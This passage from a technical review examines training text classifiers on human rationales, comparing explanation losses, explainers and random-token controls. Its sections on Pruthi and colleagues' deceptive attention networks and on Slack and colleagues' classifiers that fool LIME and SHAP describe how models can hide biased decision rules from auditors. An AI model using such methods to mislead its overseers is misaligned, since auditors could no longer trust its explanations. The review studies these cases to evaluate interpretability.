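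Joshi and colleagues used these times to work out how many annotations could be collected in a given period for a classifier with 1,000 labelled sentences. Half an hour is enough for 16 rationales, and 24 hours for 615 additional labels. They found that the two gave similar performance on average, which would make rationales nearly 50 times as efficient.

That ratio is misleading because neither of the budgets it compares improved results much. On the edited film reviews, the starting model classified all versions correctly in 71.8% of cases. The figure was 72.2% with half an hour of rationales and 71.6% with 24 hours of labels, and both changes are far smaller than the standard deviations of 4 to 9 points. It rose to 77.1% with 48 hours of labels and to 78.7% with 48 hours of labels and rationales together. On SST-2 development sentences, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.4% with 24 hours of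 labels, but only to 91.2% with half an hour of rationales.

Spending many hours on rationales alone remains untested. Annotators could produce 1,556 rationales in 48 hours, but there were only 1,000 sentences to mark, and the published results for 24 and 48 hours are identical. A developer with an hour might reasonably collect rationales for existing texts, but one with several days would do better to collect new labels, with or without rationales.

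### Consistent findings and the missing experiment

The losses differ little in accuracy on familiar kinds of text. The contrastive and attention losses were 0.9 points apart, F1 rose by at most 0.02 in the study by Qureshi and colleagues, and all 18 combinations in ER-Test scored within about a point of each other on SST-2.

Attention losses did well at classification in all three studies. They had higher accuracy than the contrastive loss, the best or joint best F1 in both English and Hinglish, and the steadiest gains on unfamiliar reviews. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also cites a 2022 study in which attention losses outperformed training the model to predict rationales as a second task. However, input × gradient was better than attention losses for natural language inference.

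The comparisons agree less about explanations. Attention led on English posts when its weights were used as the explanation, while the contrastive loss led slightly when LIME was used. ER-Test did not measure plausibility or faithfulness.

More recent studies have not filled the gap. Muscato and colleagues used a single seed and only attention as the explanation. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) used a better evaluation in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, scoring models on HateXplain with integrated gradients and SHAP, neither of which had guided the training. Their new model agreed better with annotators under both explainers, and its accuracy was 8.9 points higher than BERT's. But the model is based on RoBERTa and combines a part that predicts rationales with a loss that discourages the network from encoding which group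 a post targets, so the comparison with BERT cannot separate the effects of these changes. The study also does not compare different kinds of explanation loss. Ferreira and colleagues tested attention and input × gradient losses with explainers that had not guided the training, but did not include the contrastive loss.

A decisive experiment would compare ordinary training of one network with training that adds an attention loss, an input × gradient loss, a LIME loss with working gradients or the contrastive loss, updating every layer in each case. Each loss would need its own search for λ on validation texts, and the final comparison would use models of similar accuracy. The experiment would then evaluate every model with several explainers, including some not used in any of the losses. Five seeds per method would give 25 final models, and explaining 1,000 test posts for each model with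 LIME would take about 25 million forward passes. That is about six and a half times the computation of one run through 10,000 training texts with the LIME loss, so computation is not a major obstacle for short posts and a network the size of BERT-base.

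## Whether a lower explanation loss changes the decision

Training can lower an explanation loss by making the classifier depend more on the words that annotators marked. It can also change only the scores that the loss measures, so that the highlighted words match the annotators' choices more closely while the classifier still bases its decision on something else, such as an exclamation mark. Plausibility can improve in either case, especially when researchers measure it with the explainer that guided the training. To find out what the classifier uses, they need other evidence, such as results from other explainers or the classifier's response to edited texts.

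### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain predictions. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with input gradients in bidirectional recurrent networks. The two rankings of the words had a Kendall's τ of about 0.4 on single sentences from film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent layer with one that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.69 and about 0.65, respectively. This suggests that much of the disagreement between the rankings arose because the recurrent layer spreads information between words before attention combines them.

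They also searched for different attention weights that would leave a prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The probability was still 0.01 with the attention on entirely different words, including "was".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no trained network had produced those alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, which leaves a lot of freedom in a review of 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second network to make the same predictions as the first with attention as different as possible. This worked on long film reviews, where the second network had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. The distance between their attention weights was 0.615 out of a maximum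 of 0.693.

However, the alternative weights were less informative. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set of weights to a simple network that reads every word in isolation. The network's F1 was 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. Ordinary attention therefore contains some information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

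In one of their simpler tests, on news articles, a network with attention fixed at equal weights scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for a network that learned its attention. If a classifier hardly needs its learned attention weights, an explanation loss on attention can change them while barely reducing accuracy.

*On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal case against attention as explanation is mistaken. It isolates the part of the attention weights that affects the output and reports that this part has a causal role in predictions. Even if this is right, an attention loss applies to the full weights, so training could lower the loss by changing the part that doesn't affect the output.

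### Networks with misleading attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, deliberately trained networks to give little attention to words that they still used. They added a penalty on attention to a set *F* of forbidden words:

$$-\lambda\ln\Big(1-\sum_{i\in F}a_i\Big)$$

Since attention weights add up to one, the expression in brackets is the total attention on words outside *F*. If *F* contains every word outside a human rationale, that total is the attention on the rationale, and the penalty is an attention loss. Someone can therefore use the same formula to deceive an auditor or to teach a classifier from rationales.

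In one task, a network classified biographies as describing a woman or a man, and the labels depended entirely on the pronouns. The simplest network reached 66.8% accuracy without pronouns and 100% with them, when 99.2% of its attention was on the pronouns. The penalty reduced that share to 0.8%, but accuracy was still 99.2%. In a task that separated surgeons from other physicians, the penalty reduced attention to gendered words from 51.4% to 1.3% and accuracy from 96.3% to 96.2%. People who saw the new attention weights tended to believe that the classifier did not use gender.

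The networks compensated in several ways. Attention multiplies each word's vector by its weight, so a larger vector can offset a smaller weight. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a value of 2 contributes 1.0, as does a weight of 0.01 on a value of 100. In recurrent networks, the vectors of neighbouring words can carry a word's information instead.

A model cannot always compensate for forbidden text. When Pruthi and colleagues forbade attention to whole film-review sentences, leaving only unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, the simplest network's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, no better than guessing.

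### Local and global explainers

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether ordinary explanation losses have a similar effect when nobody intends to deceive. Their experiment depends on the distinction between local explainers, which describe a single layer, and global explainers, which trace influence through all or most of the network back to the input words. Top-layer attention is local because it shows which positions the last layer combines, but not which words supplied the information at those positions.

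Attention rollout is a simple global explainer. It combines the attention tables of all the layers:

$$R_l=\big(\tfrac12 A_l+\tfrac12 I\big)\,R_{l-1}$$

Here *A*_l is the attention table of layer *l*, *R*_l holds the combined weights up to that layer, and *R*₀ is the identity matrix *I*. The term with *I* represents the part of a token's vector that the layer passes on unchanged.

Suppose a two-layer network reads only CLS, "great" and an exclamation mark. In the lower layer, the position of "great" puts 0.2 of its attention on itself and 0.8 on the exclamation mark, while CLS attends only to itself. In the upper layer, CLS puts all its attention on the position of "great". If "great" is the rationale, an attention loss on the upper layer is already at its minimum.

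Rollout gives the exclamation mark two-thirds as much weight as "great", although top-layer attention gives it none. After the lower layer, the position of "great" holds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 from "great" and 0.4 from the exclamation mark. CLS then takes half of its new vector from that position, so its final weights are 0.3 for "great", 0.2 for the exclamation mark and 0.5 for itself.

Unmarked words can keep their influence through the lower layers when the loss is applied only to top-layer attention. Training with this loss can change the lower layers, because they produce the vectors from which the last layer calculates its attention. But the loss does not increase when a lower layer mixes an unmarked word into a marked position. A loss on attention rollout does increase, because rollout multiplies the attention weights of every layer.

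### Scores from explainers that did not guide the training

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa, an encoder for long texts, on SST-2 with losses on top-layer attention, rollout or input × gradient, using 15 random seeds for each. They applied all three explainers to every model, along with two global ones, ALTI and DecompX, which are too slow or need too much memory to use in training. ALTI works like rollout but also accounts for the vectors that attention multiplies. DecompX splits each token's vector into the parts that came from each input word and follows these parts through every component of the encoder. A second version of DecompX also follows them through the classification head, the final layers that produce the class scores. On the ordinary classifier, ALTI and DecompX did best in deletion tests of faithfulness, so they are reasonable checks.

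The table shows agreement with the rationales on SST-2 development sentences as AUC × 100, so random scores would give about 50.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Loss on attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Loss on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
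| Loss on input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

The attention loss raised the AUC of attention by 43 points but hardly changed the AUC of DecompX. The AUC of ALTI rose by 5.5 points, perhaps because its calculation includes top-layer attention. Attention also changed mostly in the layer that the loss supervised. Its AUC rose from 36 to 79 in the top layer, from 37 to 45 one layer below, and only from 31 to 32 three layers below.

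Two different rankings can agree equally well with a rationale, so equal AUCs do not prove that the explanations stayed the same. Ferreira and colleagues therefore compared the rankings directly. For DecompX without the head, the average Kendall's τ was 0.64 both between two ordinary models with different seeds and between an ordinary model and one trained with the attention loss. By this measure, the attention loss changed the explanations no more than a new random seed did. For top-layer attention, τ was 0.57 in the first comparison and −0.06 in the second. Input × gradient is a weaker check because its rankings differ greatly even between ordinary models, with a τ of 0.22.

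Results from HateXplain also fit this pattern, since LIME's explanations of BERT became no more plausible when Mathew and colleagues added their attention loss.

The losses on rollout and input × gradient barely improved even the scores they were applied to. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen the training settings by classification loss, which favours models whose explanation loss stays high when it is hard to reduce. The rollout loss ended at 0.064, although training on that loss alone reduced it to 0.032. For attention, the corresponding figures were 0.040 and 0.030.

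### Constrained training

To find out what happens when the explanation loss is really low, Ferreira and colleagues turned it into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

They first trained models on the explanation loss alone to see how low that loss could go, then set the bound *b* close to that value. During constrained training, the weight on the explanation loss rises while the loss exceeds the bound and can fall once the loss is below it.

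| Constraint on | AUC of guided explainer | AUC of DecompX | AUC of DecompX with head | F1, SST-2 test | F1, Yelp | F1, Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | – | 57.5 | 58.5 | 94.36 | 94.41 | 91.01 |
| Attention | 87.6 (from 35.6) | 56.8 | 57.6 | 94.45 | 94.52 | 90.59 |
| Rollout | 89.1 (from 27.9) | 81.3 | 76.9 | 91.11 | 92.40 | 89.56 |
| Input × gradient | 81.5 (from 50.7) | 64.8 | 61.3 | 91.59 | 88.99 | 75.80 |

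Even under the constraint, attention guidance had no visible effect on DecompX. Rollout guidance raised DecompX's AUC by 24 points without the head and 18 with it. The rankings also changed far more than they do between seeds, with τ for DecompX falling from 0.64 to 0.19. This is good evidence that the classifier had come to rely more on the marked words. Its F1 also fell by about three points on SST-2 and two on Yelp.

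Constraining a global explainer does not guarantee a comparable change in the decision. The constraint on input × gradient raised that explainer's AUC by 31 points but DecompX's by only seven. Training was also unstable, as only about one run in three reached low values for both losses, and F1 on Movie Reviews had a standard deviation of 15 points.

These results undermine the common view that explanation losses help on out-of-domain texts by making the classifier rely on the right words. The ordinary attention loss raised F1 from 91.01 to 93.10 on Movie Reviews and from 94.41 to 95.09 on Yelp, while DecompX scores stayed the same. The models that relied more on marked words did worse. Plausibility also did not predict out-of-domain F1 across individual runs, whether Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility on SST-2 or on the new texts.

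The loss of accuracy under constrained rollout does not mean that relying more on rationales is always harmful. The target gives every marked word equal weight and every other word none. A sentiment classifier may need an unmarked "but" or "although" to interpret the marked words, and a bound close to the lowest possible loss leaves it little room to use them. A looser bound might balance accuracy and reliance on rationales better, and Ferreira and colleagues call for research on how much reliance is desirable. The closer agreement with human rationales also carried over only partly to Yelp reviews. On 50 reviews with marked words, constrained rollout raised DecompX's AUC from 60.3 to 67.9, a much smaller gain than on SST-2.

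The study covers one network and one task, and its SST-2 rationales come from phrase ratings, but it directly compares guided and non-guided explainers over many seeds. Better attention scores after training with an attention loss are not enough on their own to conclude that the decision has changed.

### Partial texts and output-based losses

The contrastive rationale loss has no guided explainer, so we can't directly compare guided and non-guided scores. But LIME and SHAP, the explainers that Resck and colleagues used to evaluate the loss, also run the classifier on texts with missing words. The contrastive loss trains the classifier on short fragments, while the classification loss trains it on complete texts. A network flexible enough to treat the two differently could improve on fragments without changing its decisions on complete texts.

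In an extreme case, a classifier might give a complete review a 0.95 probability of being positive if it contains an exclamation mark and 0.05 if it doesn't. For texts with missing words, it might instead return 0.95 if "great" is present and 0.05 otherwise. Nearly all of LIME's copies lack at least one word, so LIME gives "great" a score close to 0.9 and the exclamation mark a score close to zero. But only the exclamation mark affects the prediction on the reviews people actually submit.

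In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) deliberately built classifiers of this kind. They used tabular data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants, not text. They trained a detector to recognise altered inputs. It sent real inputs to a rule that depended only on race or gender, and altered inputs to a harmless rule.

With the defendants' data, the rule for real inputs used only race, while the harmless rule used an invented feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every test case. In one example, the LIME coefficient of race went from −0.42 to 0.0, and that of the invented feature from 0.0 to 0.42. The predictions on real inputs were identical to those of the openly racist classifier. The attack was less effective against SHAP, where it removed race from first place in 84% of cases and the predictions matched the racist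 classifier's in 91%.

The experiment shows only that explanations from altered inputs can be completely wrong about how a model treats real ones. Nobody designed the contrastive loss as an attack, and it includes no detector. But a text with most of its words missing is easy to recognise, so a network could learn to treat such texts differently without anyone intending it.

How far this can happen depends on which parts of the model are trained. Resck and colleagues' TF-IDF classifier uses the same word weights for every text, so if contrastive training raises the weight of "great", the word adds the same amount to a class score in a fragment as in a complete text, apart from any rescaling for text length. They trained only the final layer of DistilBERT and BERT-Mini, which also limits how differently the model can treat fragments and complete texts. However, the frozen encoder might produce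 some features that respond to "great" mainly when it stands alone, and training could give those features more weight. Training every layer would leave the most room for a difference.

The published results give some reason for concern. The contrastive loss mainly improved sufficiency, which tests the highlighted words alone, while comprehensiveness usually fell slightly. SHAP explanations improved more than LIME explanations in several experiments, including those with BERT-Large.

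LIME and SHAP weight short fragments differently. The average HateXplain rationale is about a seventh as long as the average post. With LIME's default bandwidth, a copy of a post that keeps this share of the words has a weight of about 0.045, compared with 1 for the complete post. Shapley values give each context length the same total weight. If the loss mainly changed the classifier's response to short fragments, the change would therefore affect SHAP's explanations more than LIME's. SHAP's gain could also be larger simply because its explanations of BERT-Large had more room to improve.

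A loss on LIME scores has the same weakness in a more direct form, because it trains the classifier on the same kind of altered copies of the text that LIME later uses to explain it. An occlusion loss compares the full text with a version missing one word, so its inputs stay closer to real ones.

### A check on complete texts

A more direct test would edit complete texts while keeping them natural. In the review "This film is great and I loved it!", a developer could replace "great" with "dull", or the exclamation mark with a full stop, and measure how much the classifier's output changes. Log-odds are a better measure than probabilities because, for two classes, they equal the difference between the class scores, so they keep changing when the probability is already close to 1.

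The table shows three imaginary classifiers. The first had ordinary training, and the other two had training with an explanation loss.

| Measurement | Ordinary | Decision changed | Only fragments changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME score of "great" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in log-odds, "great" → "dull" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Fall in log-odds, "!" → "." | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

LIME cannot distinguish the last two classifiers, but the edits can. Slack and colleagues' results support this approach. When their detector could not distinguish altered inputs from real ones, the deception failed, and both LIME and SHAP identified race as the most important feature. A classifier likewise has little basis for treating naturally edited text as a special case.

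The developer would choose the edits before training and use several replacements for each word, since a replacement may have associations of its own. Comparing ordinary models trained with different seeds would show how much the responses vary by chance. For 1,000 texts with ten edits each, the test needs 11,000 forward passes per model, compared with a million for LIME. The test covers only the words the developer thinks to edit, so it can confirm a suspected cue more easily than discover an unknown one.

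Joshi and colleagues came close to this with their test on edited film reviews, where attention losses did better than ordinary training. This suggests that attention losses may sometimes make a classifier more responsive to the words that matter, which Ferreira and colleagues did not find. But the test did not include edits to irrelevant words, and it used only three seeds, so a few ordinary models that happened to train badly could account for the difference.

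### The ethical objection to plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that developers should not pursue plausibility even if they can achieve it. Readers of an explanation want to understand how the classifier reached its decision and do not need to be convinced that the decision was right. A method that rewards plausible explanations favours convincing ones even when the classifier is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the result to a lie rather than an innocent mistake, and therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue.

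In their example, one part of a system selects words from a text, and another classifies the text from those words alone. The developer trained the first part to imitate human rationales. A reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the decision. Yet the system highlights "disappointed", as a person might. The reader sees an understandable error and has no reason to suspect a bias against Iran.

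Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of steps. The classifier first decides from the complete text. A second component then selects words, and the system checks that these words alone lead to the same class. The highlight is evidence for a decision already made and cannot cause it, which rules out a hidden decision by the selecting component. However, this does not show that the highlighted words determined the original decision.

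Resck and colleagues reply that training changes how the model decides, which improves the explanations, and that their method never adjusts the explainer to convince anyone. They argue that the model does not learn how to influence LIME or SHAP, because the contrastive loss contains neither. They also cite the view that, between two equally correct explainers, people may reasonably prefer the one that agrees better with human judgement.

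The reply is right that the formula gives gradient descent no explainer score to exploit. This is an advantage over an attention loss, which Ferreira and colleagues found could improve the guided scores and leave others unchanged. But an attention loss does not adjust the explainer either. Training changes only the classifier, not the procedure for reading attention weights. So leaving the explainer alone is not enough to answer the objection.

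Explainer scores also influenced the results because Resck and colleagues selected their models partly by the AUPRC of the LIME or SHAP explanations. Choosing among 30 models gives far less opportunity to exploit an explainer than thousands of training steps would, but it still favours classifiers whose explanations look right.

The main difficulty is showing that training changed how the model decides. In a footnote, Resck and colleagues say that their method assumes a perfectly faithful explainer, and that their results suggest LIME and SHAP are good enough. But AUPRC would rise even if training had changed the model's decisions only on fragments, so those results can't show that its decisions on complete texts changed. The claim is convincing for the TF-IDF classifier, because its weights apply to both fragments and complete texts, but for a neural network it needs a test on complete texts.

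Wrong predictions need a separate test because a persuasive explanation does the most harm when the prediction is wrong. Strout and colleagues found that a network trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported its mistakes. Suppose a classifier trained with the contrastive loss wrongly labels the review of the Iranian history film negative, and LIME highlights "disappointed". If changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" reverses the prediction, the explanation misleads the reader in the way Jacovi and Goldberg fear, even though LIME itself was not trained. If that edit has no effect but replacing "disappointed" reverses the prediction, the explanation is plausible because the classifier made a mistake that a person might make, and the reader has learned something true about the classifier.

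## Whether the gains come from the human rationales

Training a classifier with an explanation loss may improve its accuracy because the words humans marked show it which evidence matters. But the extra loss could also help regardless of which words are marked, for example by making it harder for the network to memorise its training texts. Researchers can tell these effects apart by repeating the training with the wrong words marked. If accuracy rises just as much, the human rationales are not the cause. ER-Test, for instance, reports out-of-domain gains without this control.

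### Training on the wrong words

Pieke (2023), in *BERT, but Better*, trained BERT on 1,200 film reviews with a squared-error attention loss. One version used human rationales as the attention target, and another used flipped rationales, which covered every word the annotators had not marked. The table shows mean accuracy over six seeds on film reviews and two out-of-domain datasets, and how well attention agreed with the annotators on film reviews.

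| Training | Film reviews | Yelp | BeerAdvocate | AUC of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 95.0% | 65.0% | 0.66 |
| Human rationales | 84.6% | 96.0% | 65.6% | 0.77 |
| Flipped rationales | 86.0% | 95.1% | 63.8% | 0.35 |

Flipped rationales pulled attention away from the marked words, yet they gave the highest accuracy of the three conditions on film reviews, though the differences were no larger than the standard deviation of ordinary training (3.2 points). On the two out-of-domain datasets, human rationales did better than flipped ones. On one emotion detection dataset, flipped rationales lowered macro F1 from 0.46 to 0.35, but human rationales did not improve it (0.45).

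Herrewijnen and colleagues used a closer control, which marked as many random tokens in each text as the annotators had marked, avoiding the annotators' choices where possible. This is harsher than drawing from the whole text, because it directs attention to words the annotators did not mark. In SST-2, annotators' ratings mark about 10 of 22 tokens on average, so the control marks most of the rest.

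They trained BERT and DeBERTa on Movie Reviews, SST-2, HateXplain and VAST, a collection of newspaper comments for or against topics such as home schooling. Each model learned from 100, 200, 500 or all of the training texts, with three seeds. The five attention losses were KL divergence, mean squared error, mean absolute error, order loss and attention mass. The table shows BERT's F1 on the two sentiment datasets, averaged over the five losses.

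| Training texts | Film reviews: ordinary | Human | Random | SST-2: ordinary | Human | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| All | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

With 200 or more training texts, random tokens did nearly as well as human rationales. Which did better depended on the loss. With 500 film reviews, the squared-error loss gave a score of 0.92 with human rationales and 0.80 with random tokens, while the absolute-error loss gave 0.81 and 0.92. Results were similar on new kinds of text. After training on 500 film reviews, BERT's F1 on Yelp was 0.53 with ordinary training, 0.76 with human rationales and 0.74 with random tokens.

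DeBERTa had less to gain on film reviews, since ordinary training on 100 reviews already gave an F1 of 0.91. Human rationales looked useful when it trained on 500 HateXplain posts. With four of the losses, it scored 0.69 to 0.71 using human rationales and 0.45 to 0.64 using random tokens. This advantage disappeared when it trained on all the posts.

Some of the published figures are questionable. The table for BERT on HateXplain is identical to the SST-2 table, so BERT's true results on HateXplain are unknown. Many of DeBERTa's results, including the standard deviations, are the same for human and random tokens, which is very unlikely to happen in separate training runs. VAST has only 21 test texts, so a single text changes accuracy by almost five points. BERT's sentiment results are the most reliable in the study.

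### Failed training runs

The largest gains came with small training sets, but some of them may have arisen because ordinary training had mostly failed, rather than because of human rationales or regularisation. With 200 SST-2 sentences, ordinary BERT had an F1 of 0.37, close to the score of about 0.33 for a classifier that gives every text the same label when the classes are equally common. This is a different problem from overfitting.

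Herrewijnen and colleagues searched for a learning rate and a λ for each loss and training set, with 20 trials each. For the KL loss on the same 200 sentences, the search selected a learning rate of 0.00000001, far too low to change BERT much in 65 training steps. The resulting F1 was 0.46 with human rationales and 0.47 with random tokens. The other four losses had normal learning rates and reached 0.84 to 0.89. Part of the apparent benefit may depend on which settings the search happened to find. Repeating ordinary training with the learning rates that worked for the attention losses, and with more seeds, would show how much of the benefit does.

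The paper lists one learning rate and one λ per loss, so the random-token control apparently used settings chosen for human rationales. The hyperparameter search therefore probably did not favour the random tokens.

### SHAP explanations after training

If human rationales had taught BERT to rely on the marked words, SHAP should have given those words higher scores. On SST-2 with all training sentences, the attention losses raised the AUC of BERT's attention from 0.49 to between 0.74 and 0.83, but the AUC of SHAP fell from 0.64 to between 0.60 and 0.62. When random tokens replaced the human rationales, the AUC of SHAP was 0.61 or 0.62. This agrees with what Ferreira and colleagues found with other non-guided explainers.

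DeBERTa on the full HateXplain dataset is an exception. The AUC of SHAP rose from 0.57 to 0.68–0.75 with human rationales and to 0.65–0.74 with random tokens, so the annotators' choices explain little of the improvement.

SHAP explanations also tended to agree better with annotators when the classifier was more accurate. Anything that improves a poorly trained classifier may therefore make its explanations more plausible. A study that reports better accuracy and better explanations after training on rationales needs a random-token control for both.

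### The shuffled-label test

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an attention loss adds noise to training, which keeps the network from memorising its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a text's content no longer predicted its label. With two equally common classes, a classifier then does best on new texts by predicting a probability of 0.5 every time, which gives a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. It can get a lower loss on the training texts only by memorising them.

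Without an attention loss, BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps and DeBERTa after about 70. With an attention loss, neither model converged within the roughly 150 steps shown. The curves for human and random tokens looked similar.

This is good evidence that an attention loss can hinder memorisation whichever words it targets, but weaker evidence that this effect explains the gains with correct labels, because the experiment does not relate the two. "Noise" is also imprecise, because the human target for a text stays the same throughout training, so the network has to learn a second task alongside the labels.

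Not every extra loss helps, since one meant to spread attention evenly over all tokens gave about the same results as ordinary training. This may be because of how the researchers calculated it. They describe taking a softmax of the attention weights, and if this means a second softmax, it flattens the weights before the loss is computed. For example, weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 become roughly 0.38, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.21, which already have 97% of the maximum entropy, so the loss would have almost nothing left to correct.

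A stronger test of the noise hypothesis would compare attention losses with standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as dropout, weight decay and early stopping, giving each method the same number of tuning trials. If the standard methods improved accuracy as much, a developer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to pay for rationales.

### Planted punctuation

Human rationales mattered more when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues put exclamation marks in positive film reviews and question marks in negative ones, altering 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 training reviews. The random tokens never included either mark, so both the random tokens and the human rationales discouraged attention to the cue, but only the human rationales directed attention to useful words.

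The table shows the results with 75% altered. "Clean" reviews have their original punctuation, and "flipped" reviews have the marks swapped between the classes.

| Attention loss | BERT, clean: human | BERT, clean: random | DeBERTa, flipped: human | DeBERTa, flipped: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mean squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
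| Order loss | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Attention mass | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Without an attention loss, BERT's F1 on clean reviews was 0.55. Adding a squared-error attention loss raised it to 0.83 with human rationales but only to 0.57 with random tokens. Four of the five losses worked better with human rationales than with random tokens, and the fifth, order loss, showed no difference.

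This setting resembles training on very little data. Punctuation alone predicts the label in the 375 altered reviews, so the network has to learn from the words only in the other 125. Ordinary BERT scores 0.55 here, close to the 0.57 it scores after training on 100 unaltered reviews. Adding human rationales trains the network to attend to opinion words in all 500 reviews.

However, BERT kept using the cue, and its F1 on flipped reviews was 0.00 or 0.01 with every loss. Suppose the punctuation adds 4 to the log-odds of the correct class and the words add 0.1. This classifier does little better than guessing on clean reviews. If training on rationales raises the contribution of the words to 2, it will usually get clean reviews right, but it will still get flipped reviews wrong because the total is 2 − 4 = −2. F1 on flipped reviews improves only once the words can outweigh the punctuation. This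 began to happen with 25% of the reviews altered. F1 on flipped reviews was then 0.07 with ordinary training, 0.27 with squared error on human rationales and 0.09 with squared error on random tokens.

DeBERTa depended less on the cue. Even with 75% of reviews altered, ordinary training gave an F1 of 0.88 on clean reviews, though only 0.05 on flipped ones. Absolute error raised the F1 on flipped reviews to 0.37 with human rationales and 0.20 with random tokens. This gap could easily be chance, because the standard deviation for human rationales was 0.24 over three seeds. Order loss did better on flipped reviews, but its F1 on clean reviews fell to 0.69 with human rationales and 0.73 with random tokens.

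Even for BERT, which clearly improved, the AUC of SHAP barely changed. It went from 0.54 to 0.55, while F1 on clean reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.83. AUC can stay almost the same here even when the ranking of tokens changes noticeably. A film review has 489 tokens on average, of which annotators marked 33. If 25 of the other 456 tokens were punctuation marks that outranked every marked word, moving all 25 to the bottom of the ranking would raise AUC by only 25/456, or 0.055. The classifier may therefore make its decisions differently after training even if AUC does not change, and the results on clean reviews suggest that it does.

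The planted cue is an extreme case because it perfectly predicts the label of every text that contains it. Most accidental cues are weaker, and human rationales had no consistent advantage on the ordinary datasets, which presumably contain some of these cues.

### Text length and the best λ

Higher values of λ made human rationales more effective against the planted cue, but the same value does not suit every loss or dataset. One reason is text length. In a text of *n* tokens, the average attention weight is 1/*n*. Suppose a token has this weight and its target is *c*/*n*. The mismatch at that token then enters the three losses as follows:

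$$\text{KL: }\frac{c}{n}\ln c\qquad\text{absolute error: }\frac{|c-1|}{n}\qquad\text{squared error: }\frac{(c-1)^2}{n^2}$$

KL divergence sums these terms over all *n* tokens, so length cancels. The two error losses take the mean, which leaves a factor of 1/*n* for absolute error and 1/*n*² for squared error. HateXplain posts average 27 tokens in this study and film reviews are about 18 times as long, so squared error should be about 330 times smaller on film reviews. Herrewijnen and colleagues found it nearly 900 times smaller on an untrained BERT. The share of marked tokens also differs between the datasets, which explains part of the remaining difference. KL divergence was almost the same on both, at 0.084 and 0.085.

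To correct for this, they divided the classification loss by the attention loss on an untrained model and multiplied the attention loss by this ratio. A λ of 1 then gives both losses equal weight at the start of training. The best λ still varied widely. For BERT with absolute error on film reviews, it was 1.13 with 100 reviews, 0.13 with 200, 25.51 with 500 and 0.61 with all 1,472. The two losses fall at different speeds, so their weights do not stay equal during training. But jumps this large probably also reflect chance, because the search had only 20 trials to cover both λ and the learning rate, and only 182 reviews for validation.

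### Annotators who mark different words

Human rationales may also help less than expected because they vary between annotators. Muscato and colleagues report a Krippendorff's α of 0.49 for the rationales in HateXplain and 0.62 for those in the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain. The average overlap between annotators' rationales (IoU) was 0.35 in HateXplain and 0.67 in HateBRXplain.

Annotators can mark different words because they have different labels in mind. In one HateXplain post about immigrants and liberals, two annotators chose "hateful". The third chose "offensive" and was the only one to mark "idiot". Taking the union of all the marks keeps this word, which a majority vote would discard, so the target mixes reasons for two classes.

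To see how much this matters, Muscato and colleagues trained Supervised Rational Attention, which supervises one attention head, on four versions of the rationales.

| Rationale | English: accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Portuguese: accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.904 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| Union | 0.674 | 0.612 | 0.428 | 0.897 | 0.556 | 0.259 |
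| Random tokens | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.380 | 0.904 | 0.535 | 0.268 |
| Soft, with KL loss | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.406 | 0.909 | 0.655 | 0.388 |

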